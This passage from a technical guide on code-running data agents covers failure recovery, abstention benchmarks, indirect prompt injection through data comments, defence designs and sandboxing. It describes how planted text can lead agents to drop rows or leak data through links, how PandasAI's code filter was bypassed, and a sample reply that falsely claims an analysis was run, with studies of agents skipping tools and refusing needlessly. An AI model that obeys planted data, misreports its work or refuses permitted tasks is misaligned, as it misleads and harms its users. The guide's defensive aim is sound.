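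The agent should also consider why the code failed before choosing an alternative. A sandbox may be kept offline for security, so if a download fails, the agent should ask the user to upload the file instead of trying other ways to reach the network.

The agent should label partial results clearly. If one of twelve monthly files won't open, it can report revenue for the other eleven months and name the missing one.

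The order of preference can change with the user and the data. A script is little help to someone who has never used Python, and adding up three purchases directly is faster than using a script.

### Good and bad replies without an interpreter

Suppose the owner pastes the two small tables into a chat with a model that has no interpreter. A good reply would be:

> I can't run code here, so I worked this out by reading the tables. North is 100 + 300 = 400 and South is 200. That makes 600, which matches the total of your three orders. Customer 2 appears twice in the customer table, and I counted their order once.

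The owner can check every step in a few seconds. A bad reply could give the same figures:

> I ran the analysis on your files. Revenue is 400 in North and 200 in South.

The agent ran no analysis, and the owner does not learn about the repeated customer. They may also trust the same claim next month, when the file is too long to check by eye.

With three million orders, the model cannot do the sum by reading, and any precise total in its reply would be made up. A good reply would be:

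> I can't run code here, and three million orders are too many to add up by reading. This script should give you the totals. I haven't tested it, so I'd check that the regional totals add up to the last figure it prints.

```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv").drop_duplicates()
joined = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id",
                      how="left", validate="many_to_one")
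print(joined.groupby("region", dropna=False)["amount"].sum())
print(orders["amount"].sum())
```

The script removes identical customer rows and stops with an error if a customer still appears twice, for instance under two regions. It keeps orders from unknown customers and totals them on a separate line.

The model could instead estimate the totals from the first few thousand orders, but order files are often sorted by date. If the shop started selling in the South last year, the early rows would contain no southern orders.

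### Table arithmetic with and without code

An estimate is acceptable only if the model can do the arithmetic reliably without code, and its accuracy falls as the calculation gets longer. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compared written reasoning with executed programs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. With execution, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 97.85% of the main set of arithmetic problems and Qwen3.5-27B solved 97.10%. Both did better than with written reasoning, and the gap grew with the number of operations. On some other datasets, the advantage shrank or reversed.

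The gap was wider on the algorithmic problems in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026). Six models solved between 42% and 53% of 1,113 problems when a computer ran their code, but 13% to 24% without execution. The models were mostly small or older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini.

Long inputs make errors more likely. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested questions that combine facts from many documents, such as how many contracts expire this quarter. The model Qwen3-Next-80B answered 92.6% correctly on inputs of about 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), 80.8% at 128,000 tokens and 59.6% at 200,000. At five tokens per order, three million orders would be 15 million tokens, 75 times the longest of these inputs.

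A model that cannot read the whole table has to work from a sample. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the average price of Toyotas made after 2015 in a table of 48,213 car listings. The answer depends on 1,284 rows, and the average of the few that fit in a short prompt can easily differ from the true one.

Bolourani and colleagues tested three small models on questions about large tables. On one set of 304 questions, the models answered 13.5% to 23.4% correctly when they read as much of the table as fitted in about 24,000 tokens. Accuracy rose to between 30.9% and 41.8% with TableRouter, which uses ordinary software to calculate relevant statistics from the whole table or pick out relevant rows before the model answers. In a separate experiment, supplying calculated statistics raised accuracy by up to 40 points even when the model already had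 every row it needed, so missing rows are only part of the problem.

Even counting can go wrong. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a question about how many rows of a table have an empty summary. The right answer was 26, which ASTRA found by writing code. One rival system planned the count correctly but returned all 46 rows, and another made mistakes while listing the rows one by one.

Code can be almost perfectly reliable when the task is clear and the data are clean. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model each wrote programs for 1,200 tasks that combine structured records, and all the programs gave the right answer. A method that combined the records inside the model, without code, scored 91.08% with Qwen and 99.25% with Gemma. These tasks specified the operation exactly and avoided the ambiguous definitions and damaged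 data that cause many silent errors.

Longer sums are much more likely to be wrong. If a model handles each number correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets a sum of three numbers right 99.7% of the time, but a sum of 1,000 numbers right only 37% of the time. The strongest models probably do better than those in these studies, but the studies don't establish how many rows a model can safely read. A sensible limit is what the user can check, which means a handful of sums with the working shown. For anything longer, a rough figure may help the owner decide whether a region is worth a closer look, but it isn't reliable enough for a tax return.

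### How much retrying helps

Suppose an analysis has 20 steps and each fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the agent retries each failed step once, the chance that a step fails both times is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so the chance of finishing rises to 0.9975^20, or about 95%. This adds only one retry per analysis on average, because 5% of 20 is one. A second retry raises the chance of finishing to 99.75%.

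Failures during an outage aren't independent, because whatever caused the first attempt to fail is probably still there a second later. If half of all retries fail, each step fails for good 2.5% of the time and the chance of finishing drops to about 60%. If the interpreter is down for an hour, every retry in that hour fails. Retrying also doesn't fix a misspelled column name, since the same code produces the same error.

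Retries therefore need a limit on both their number and their total time. The agent's software should also wait longer before each attempt, say one second, then two, then four. This gives a short outage time to end and keeps many agents from overloading a server as it recovers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool up to three times. Once the agent reaches either limit, it should move to the next fallback.

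The 95% is the chance that the analysis finishes. The result can still be wrong, because a silent error does not trigger a retry.

### Error codes and timeouts

The agent must identify the kind of failure to choose a fallback. Anthropic defines separate error codes for its code execution tool, which suit different responses.

| Error code | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| `unavailable` | The tool is temporarily unavailable | Wait and retry |
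| `too_many_requests` | The developer has exceeded a usage limit | Wait longer, then retry |
| `execution_time_exceeded` | The run took too long | Split the work into smaller runs |
| `invalid_tool_input` | The call contains invalid parameters | Correct the call |
| `output_file_too_large` | The output is too big | Print a summary |
| `file_not_found` | The file does not exist | Check the file names, then ask the user |

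Some timeouts don't produce an error code. If a single block of Python exceeds Anthropic's 90-second limit, the tool returns an ordinary result with a nonzero return code and a message about the timeout. Software that checks only for error codes would miss it. The newest version of the tool gives Claude the limit in advance, so Claude can plan long calculations around it.

Custom tools need similar signals. Anthropic's interface and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, let software mark a result as an error, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery*. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, turns a crash inside a tool into a message for the model.

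### Lost variables and half-finished files

A retry is safe only if the agent knows what the failed run left behind. If a restart erases a variable, code that uses it stops with an error, but other losses can go unnoticed. Suppose the agent had removed the second row for customer 2, but only in memory. After a restart, it reloads the original files and reruns only the join and the sum. The code runs without an error, but the duplicate is back and the total is 800 again.

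The agent can keep the whole analysis in one script, rerun it from the start, and save the results of any slow steps to files. Under Anthropic's current rules, a container's files remain available for up to 30 days if the developer reuses the container. After that, a request for the old container returns an error, and the agent has to upload the data to a new one and start again.

Files can mislead too. If a run stops while writing a million rows, it may leave a file with the first 600,000, which opens normally and looks complete. A safer program writes to a temporary file and renames it only when it has finished:

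```python
totals.to_csv("totals.tmp")
os.replace("totals.tmp", "totals.csv")
```

Any file called `totals.csv` is then complete, although it may be an older version.

A timeout also leaves it unclear whether the code ran. If the code adds September's revenue to a running list and the connection drops just after, a retry will add it again. Programmers try to make such steps idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Here, the code could replace any existing entry for September instead of adding another.

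### How well agents recover from failures

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark that measures recovery from tool failures. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. The researchers ran each task with working tools and with four kinds of failure. The tool returned either an error or a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative price, and either failure could be temporary or permanent.

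With a prompt that warned about failures, the nine models recovered at these average rates:

| | Tool returned an error | Tool returned a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary failure | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent failure | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The models handled temporary errors well because a retry was enough. After a permanent error, they had to find another tool or, if there was none, stop and report the problem. A hundred of the tasks had no alternative tools, which is the situation a data agent faces when its only interpreter is down. When a tool in these tasks failed permanently with an error, the models rarely stopped and reported it unless the prompt told them they could.

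| Model | Correctly stopped, standard prompt | Correctly stopped, prompt that warned about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 21% |

The standard prompt told the models to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping. The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested may have helped for the same reason. Finding a substitute was easier, and under the standard prompt Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 55% of tasks where a permanently broken tool had a direct replacement.

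Larger models alone may not solve this. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points when the tools worked, but only 4.9 points in recovery.

Agents also answer without a tool when the tool is working. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool and 250 that did not. The tools always worked, but they returned values that differed from what a model might remember, so Soni could tell whether the model had used the returned values. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly on 86.33% of the 750 questions. It skipped the tool on 11.80% and ignored the result on 1.74%.

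Skipping the tool was the most common mistake for 18 of the 19 models. A developer should therefore make sure that a data agent has tried to run code before it gives an estimate. Ordinary software can do this by checking whether the agent ran any code before it sent a reply containing calculated figures.

### Signals for failures that look like success

Sethi and colleagues proposed flagging unsignalled failures before the model sees them. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested a system that does this in *Outcome Monitors*. It learns rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always above zero. When a result breaks a rule, the system passes the result to the model with a note that names the problem and lists other tools to try. The model then decides what to do.

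On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with unsignalled failures, the notes raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The system detected 79.6% of wrong results and raised false alarms on 1.39% of sound ones. When the researchers introduced kinds of failure that its rules were not designed for, it detected only 46% of them.

A warning helped only when it came with a list of alternative tools. *Bench2Robust* (2026) similarly reports that a small model improved by 11.7 to 16.8 percentage points when it received a map of alternative tools and statistics on which recoveries had worked before.

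*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) puts more weight on diagnosis. After an agent had failed a task, briefly explaining what was wrong with its tools was enough to turn most failures into successes. Both findings can hold if some agents don't know what went wrong and others have no alternative to try, so a good message should explain the problem and offer an option. For the shop, the message could be "The join turned three orders into four rows. Check for repeated customer numbers, or ask the owner which row is right."

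### Knowing when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing tool or contradictory instructions. To pass, an agent has to act on the original task and refuse or ask for clarification on the changed one. An agent that always refuses or always goes ahead scores zero.

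| Model | Tool missing from the start | Tool fails during the task | All eight kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 49.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 66.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 76.1% | 52.5% |
| Average of 17 models | 67% | 56% | 45.7% |

The first two columns show cases similar to a data agent that has no interpreter and one whose run fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed almost all the pairs in the first case but only half in the second. Models had the most trouble with conflicting evidence, where they passed 28% of pairs on average. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the agents' failures to stop came after a tool result had revealed it.

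Seven models stopped too late, cancelling a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A data agent could make a similar mistake by overwriting the customer file before it discovers that the order file won't open. The agent should open every input and check that it can finish before it changes anything. Agents also need to explain why they stopped, which they failed to do in 17.8% of the runs where stopping was right.

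Small differences between models mean little here, because each model attempted each task once and the overall scores are uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way. Language models also created the tasks and judged the replies, although three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed.

### Whether refusals make the agent useless

Training an agent to stop may make it stop too often, but in *AgentAbstain* the trade-off between refusing tasks and carrying them out was weak across all models and problems, with a correlation of −0.25. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks it should refuse (79.0%) than on those it should carry out (76.5%), and it probably refused some of the latter needlessly. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out but refused only 65.4% of the others.

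An agent can be honest about a failed tool and still be useful. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that ties an agent's claims to evidence, using 100 tasks in which a required tool had failed. Agents under the policy made far fewer unsupported claims, and most of their replies were still useful. Because every task involved a failed tool, the experiment cannot show how often the policy would cause agents to refuse when their tools work.

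An agent that declines at the first error will turn down requests it could have finished. One that tries the other fallbacks first will usually have something to offer, such as eleven months of a year's revenue or a script the user can run. If an analysis has 20 steps, each attempt at a step has a 5% chance of failing, and the agent retries once, only about one analysis in twenty would need a fallback beyond the retry. If an agent declines much more often than its interpreter fails, the developer should rerun some of the declined requests to see how many it could have finished.

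## Instructions hidden in the data

The shop adds a comment box to its checkout page, and the order file gains a column:

| customer_id | amount | comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Please leave with a neighbour |
| 2 | 200 | Gift, no receipt in the box |
| 3 | 300 | *(a sentence addressed to the AI model that will analyse this file)* |

Pandas treats the third comment as text, like the other two, and code that adds up the amounts doesn't use it. But the language model that writes the code may also read the comment and follow its instructions.

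This is indirect prompt injection. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), it happens when instructions in outside content influence an agent even though their source has no authority to direct it. In direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction. The shop's owner has no reason to attack their own files, so indirect injection is the main danger here.

### How a comment reaches the code

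Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model receives the user's request and the contents of any document as a single sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow. A developer can ask the model to ignore instructions in the data, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

When the agent previews the order file, the tool result includes the third comment, so the model has both the owner's request and the customer's sentence in its context. If the model follows the customer's sentence when it writes the next piece of code, that code does something the owner didn't ask for. The platform has no record of which text influenced the model, so it runs the code like any other.

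In a file of 40,000 orders, a five-row preview would probably miss the comment. But some checks for silent errors, such as listing distinct values or sampling the rows that a pattern failed to match, print the entries that look unusual. Error messages can also contain cell contents. For example, when Python fails to convert text to a number, the message normally quotes the text. Careful inspection therefore makes an agent more likely to read a planted sentence.

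### Who can write to the data

An attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation with the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that it is enough to place content somewhere the agent will read it, such as a database record. Anyone who orders from the shop can do this, as can a supplier who writes the product descriptions in a catalogue or a job applicant whose CV goes into a table of candidates.

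Even more people can add text to logs. A server often records the username typed in a failed login, so a stranger with no account can put text of their choice in the file.

People already put instructions to AI systems in documents. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a petition in Brazil that included lawyers' instruction to the court's AI system. The system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid white text in his court filings to influence any AI that read them. He lost his electronic filing privileges, although the court said it didn't use AI to review filings. Neither attempt took much technical skill. Instructions can be hidden in spreadsheets too, because pandas reads white text and hidden columns that the owner would not notice in Excel.

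### Theft, damage and wrong answers

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. A data agent usually meets the first condition and often the second. Limiting the sandbox's network access only partly addresses the third, because the agent's reply can also carry data out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that put private data into a web link or the address of an image. The data leaves when the user clicks the link or the chat window loads the image, even if the interpreter is offline.

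Some attacks can steal data without the user clicking anything. Smith cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email make the assistant leak sensitive data before the user opened the message. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

The damage depends on what the agent has permission to change. If it has only copies of the two files in a temporary container, the owner can upload them again if the agent damages them. An agent that can write to the shop's live database could delete or alter real orders.

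A planted instruction can produce a wrong answer without network access, special permission or an error. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of planted instructions on the web, notes that they can lead an agent to suppress or falsify information. In the shop example, the model might treat customer 3's order as a test order and drop it before adding up the amounts. Reported revenue for North would fall from 400 to 100, and the reply would look normal. The overall total would no longer match the 600 in the order file, but a model that followed the planted sentence could also skip that check. The owner therefore has to compare the totals themselves or use software that the model cannot change.

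Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026) identify this risk in their own system, Sieve, in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*. Sieve turns a security analyst's question into code that searches a log, for example to find addresses with many failed logins. It puts sample lines from the log in the prompt to show the model what the log looks like, so anyone whose actions are logged may have written part of the prompt.

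Sieve instructs the model to treat the lines only as examples of the format. It also scans the code for forbidden operations, then runs it in a sandbox without network access or permission to write files outside its working folder. Luo and colleagues write that these measures are no guarantee, because a well-crafted line could still lead to code that passes every safety check and returns plausible but wrong results. For example, an intruder could benefit from a search that leaves out their own address.

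The chance that a planted line reaches the model depends on how Sieve samples the log. Suppose it picks 100 lines at random from the 35,329 in the researchers' SSH log, which records remote logins. A single planted line would have a 0.3% chance of being picked. If an attacker had produced 1,000 of the lines, the chance that at least one reaches the model would be about 94% (1 − (1 − 1,000/35,329)^100). Sieve can also include one example of every message format it finds. A line unlike any other may then count as its own format, which would guarantee that it appears in the prompt.

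Luo and colleagues designed Sieve for analysts who are investigating logs their organisation has already collected and who have to consider suspicious lines anyway. For less trustworthy logs, the researchers suggest removing suspicious text before sampling, having a person review the code, or generating the code several times and comparing the results. Comparing results would work best if each attempt used different sample lines, since a planted line that appeared in every prompt could distort every result in the same way.

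### Attack success by channel

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed against agents that write and run code. It tested two open-source agents, Open Interpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter, with six models, one of which was run in both. The attacks covered 25 risky tasks, such as reading sensitive files, with 30 test cases for each. An agent can refuse in words and still run the code, so the study counted an attack as successful only if inspecting the container confirmed its effect.

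The malicious instruction arrived in one of four ways. It could be in the user's prompt, in a tool result, or after an invented conversation history in which the agent had obeyed a similar request and received praise. It could also be a rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that took effect when the user's message contained a trigger word.

| Channel | OpenCodeInterpreter | Open Interpreter | Average of all configurations |
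|---|---|---|---|
| Invented history | 70.9% | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| Tool result | 76.5% | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| User's prompt | 55.5% | 64.7% | 59.4% |
| Rule in the system prompt | 10.2% | 33.9% | 20.3% |

Ba and colleagues conclude that agents place too much trust in tool results and history, while their defences concentrate on the user's prompt.

The evidence for tool results is weaker than the averages suggest. In OpenCodeInterpreter, the "tool result" attack replaced the model's code with the attacker's, which a customer's comment cannot do. The model had no opportunity to refuse, so the 76.5% measures how often the agent's code filter and sandbox let harmful code through. The test of Open Interpreter is closer to the shop's situation, because the model had to read the tool result and write the harmful code itself. In that agent, attacks through tool results and through the user's prompt succeeded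 almost equally often, and GPT-4o was slightly more vulnerable to the user's prompt (70.3% versus 68.7%).

The history result also says little about data files, since a customer can't normally edit the agent's past conversations.

The form of the instruction made a clearer difference. Across the six models, attacks through tool results succeeded 75.9% of the time when they described the harmful code step by step in words, and 64.2% when they contained the code itself. A filter that searches the comment column for Python would miss the instructions written in words, which succeeded more often.

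The models were old or small. Three were specialised models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall rate, at 48.0%. Some tasks were also mild, such as listing the files in a folder, which a data agent does routinely. The percentages therefore can't predict how today's leading models would respond to a planted comment.

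Newer test results support the ranking of the channels. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and external content.

### Keeping the data away from the model

Ba and colleagues recommend that software label everything a tool returns as untrusted and require a safeguard, such as human approval, before any of it becomes executable code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that once a model has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The protection then doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

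They apply this rule to ten example applications, including a data agent that queries SQL databases and analyses the results in Python. They start with an unprotected version of this agent, then consider three sets of safeguards.

The unprotected agent has complete access to the database, can run any Python code and reads every result. Its users need no programming skills, but an instruction in the database or in a user's question could lead the agent to steal or alter data, or to crash the server.

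The second design keeps the contents of the database away from the model. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. The model receives the owner's question and a description of the tables. It learns that `orders` contains a customer number, an amount and a text comment, but it receives no rows.
2. It writes the whole program, including the join, the sum and any chart.
3. The interpreter runs the program on the real files.
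4. The software shows the output directly to the owner, without returning it to the model.

The planted sentence still passes through the interpreter, but only as text in a column that the program doesn't use. It cannot influence the code because the model finished writing before the program opened the file.

The third design puts the interpreter in a sandbox with only the connections it needs. The sandbox is necessary even if the model never reads the database, because a malicious user request could still produce harmful code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that the sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful. They consider sandboxing less important for SQL queries, because SQL can do less than Python and the database can enforce its own access rights.

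The fourth design adds checks on what enters and leaves the model. Asking the user to approve every data transfer soon becomes impractical, because every question and round of code adds more approvals. Tired users may approve something unsafe. Automatic checks can handle more transfers, but they sometimes block harmless requests, and attackers can learn to fool them.

### What the agent loses

Under the second design, the agent can still run one query and draw a chart, but it can no longer check whether the data is sufficient, detect inconsistent region names, or assess whether the answer makes sense.

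Sieve's results give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost. Luo and colleagues scored its answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when an answer misses correct rows or includes wrong ones. The figures below are averages for code written with and without examples of each message format.

| Questions | With format examples | With a single sample line |
|---|---|---|
| All logs | 0.939 | 0.755 |
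| Complex questions about Linux audit logs | 0.910 | 0.487 |
| Complex questions about scheduled-job logs | 0.991 | 0.991 |

Audit logs have hundreds of message formats, while the log of scheduled jobs has seven. The shop's amounts are similarly regular, so the agent could total them almost as well without reading them. If it couldn't read the comments, it would be much worse at finding delivery complaints, because it would have to guess how customers word them.

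The agent also needs feedback to correct its errors. In another test, Sieve's average score fell from 0.947 to 0.724 when the model couldn't see its errors and retry. But much of that feedback would be safe to return. Without retries, an average of 23% of queries failed because Sieve's safety check rejected the code, which could explain most of the drop. A rejection message is about the model's own code, so it doesn't need to contain any data. For other errors, the software can return the error type and line number and omit the text that caused the error.

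Numbers are safe to return for the same reason, so the model can still compare row counts before and after a join. A malicious customer might be able to change one of those counts but couldn't fit an instruction into it.

For the comments, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a pattern called map-reduce. A separate copy of a model, with no tools, reads each comment and may return only a permitted value such as "delivery", "quality" or "other". Ordinary software rejects any other reply and counts the valid ones. The planted sentence could put its own comment in the wrong category, as the customer could by writing a misleading comment, but it couldn't affect how the other comments are categorised.

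This protection is expensive because 40,000 comments require 40,000 separate model calls. Putting 100 comments in each call would be cheaper, but one planted sentence could then change the categories assigned to the other 99. Somebody also has to choose the categories in advance, which is difficult if the owner is trying to find out what customers are complaining about.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes a looser arrangement. Before the agent uses a tool, the model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits. A model then extracts the values that fit and discards the rest. A field restricted to amounts between 0 and 10,000 cannot carry a written instruction, but a comment field still can. The extracting model must also read the untrusted text, so this protects less well than keeping the text away from every model.

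### What the design leaves open

The owner can introduce an attack by accident, for instance by pasting a supplier's email that contains planted instructions along with a question. Keeping the table's rows away from the model doesn't prevent this, because the instructions are in the request itself.

The description of the tables can be untrustworthy too. A supplier who sends a file has also chosen its column names, and a column name can contain an instruction to the model. The owner's software should replace unfamiliar names with neutral ones or accept only names from an approved list.

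Many owners will also want the results explained in words. A model that writes the explanation has to read the output, which may include region names or comments that customers typed. That model should therefore have no tools, and the software should remove links and images from its reply. A developer could remove more of these risks by letting the model choose only among prepared queries, but it then couldn't answer questions that nobody had prepared for.

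### Filters

Hosted data agents such as ChatGPT and Claude let the model read the results of its code, so they depend on other defences. One is a filter, often a small model, that scans text for planted instructions before the main model reads it.

A filter can do harm by removing too much. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags. Under one attack on an agent using the small model Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard stopped most injections, but the agent finished only 16.19% of users' tasks because the discarded documents contained information it needed. In the shop example, discarding customer 3's whole order because of its comment would reduce North's revenue to 100, the wrong answer an attacker might have wanted. A filter for tables should blank the suspicious cell, keep the rest of the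 row and tell the user.

Filters have improved. Anthropic tested its browser agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that combined many known techniques. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In a later browser test, safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The two tests used different attacks, so the higher starting rate does not mean the newer model was weaker.

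### Trained resistance

Developers also train models to resist hidden instructions. They generate attacks automatically, often with another model, and reward the model being trained for continuing with the user's task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI trained the model using its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also based the test on it, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often.

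A test by the security firm Gray Swan allows some comparison between developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
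| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic published these figures in the system card for Opus 5, and they predate GPT-6 Astra. On a single attempt, the attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5.

The number of attempts and the setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, that chance was still 57.1%. A data agent's setting is more like the coding environment, but a customer who adds a comment to every order also gets many attempts. Unlike the attacker in many tests, the customer usually can't see how the agent responded and adjust the next comment.

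The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes if the true success rate were 2.3%. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

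This level of resistance is probably enough for an owner analysing figures they entered themselves. A company that combines comments from strangers with data it must not leak has a stronger reason to keep those comments away from the model that writes the code, because even a low failure rate lets some attacks through.

Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on 7,132 working attacks found by one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 found by a second tool. They then tried three new attacks on both copies, using 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The copy trained on the larger collection also did worse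 in two of the other three comparisons.

The researchers think this happened partly because the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% versus 61.86%). Attackers who could rewrite their instructions about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

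## Isolating the interpreter from the machine and the network

Filters and training stop most planted instructions, but a few get through, and a model can also write damaging code by mistake. Operators of data agents should therefore expect the interpreter to run harmful code eventually, and should limit what that code can reach.

### Why screening the code is not enough

Inspecting each program and refusing to run the dangerous ones would take fewer resources than isolating the interpreter. PandasAI, an open-source Python library, took this approach. It uses a language model to turn a question about a table into Python or SQL, then runs that code inside the application that called the library. Its developers blocked certain imports and kept lists of what the code was allowed to use.

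According to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA used malicious prompts to get past these restrictions in PandasAI 2.4.3 and earlier. An attacker could have used the flaw (CVE-2024-12366) to take over the computer running PandasAI or attack the services connected to it.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* traces the filter's failure to libraries that load other libraries. The filter allowed a few trusted libraries, but these had already imported others that it would have blocked, and the model's code could reach the blocked libraries through the trusted ones.

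Fixing individual gaps didn't solve the problem. An outside researcher first reported an issue publicly in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more issues in June 2024, and the maintainers blocked its example in July, but in November NVIDIA showed other ways around the filter. The maintainers later had a language model judge whether code was safe, but NVIDIA expects attackers to get around this check too. The maintainers also released a sandbox.

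NVIDIA concludes that filtering is a useful extra, but only isolation can contain the code reliably. NVIDIA has some interest in this conclusion because it offers tools for building sandboxed agents. But the business-planning company Pigment reached the same conclusion while building a data agent for its customers, as *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution* (Blondel, Busser and Loisel) explains.

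A filter that searches for forbidden words misses harmful code that doesn't contain them. More thorough analysis is also limited, because no program can predict what every other program will do when it runs. A checker must therefore let some harmful programs through or reject some harmless ones.

### Five ways to isolate the code

The host is the machine that runs a sandbox. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory and network connections. Programs use these by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the host the code can interact with directly.

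| Method | Shared with the host | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python | The whole process, including its memory and permissions | Forbidden functions, unless the code finds a way around the rules | Few libraries |
| Container | The kernel | Access to the host's other files and programs | Very little |
| gVisor | The kernel, but the code cannot call it directly | Most attacks on bugs in the host's kernel | Slower system calls |
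| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Memory for a second kernel |
| WebAssembly in the browser | The user's browser and computer | Any contact with the developer's servers, apart from web requests | Speed, libraries and data size |

Restricted Python removes dangerous functions from the language and runs code in the application's own process, so it starts instantly and needs no extra machines. But a single gap in the restrictions exposes everything the application can access. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-40217* describes a server whose developers had written their own restricted Python. Code could escape the restrictions and run with the highest privileges inside the server's container, although by default only an administrator could submit code. The developers replaced their version with RestrictedPython,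 an established tool of the same kind.

This method suits short formulas better than data analysis. Pandas needs to open files and load other modules, so a developer who permits pandas restores many of the functions that the restrictions were meant to remove.

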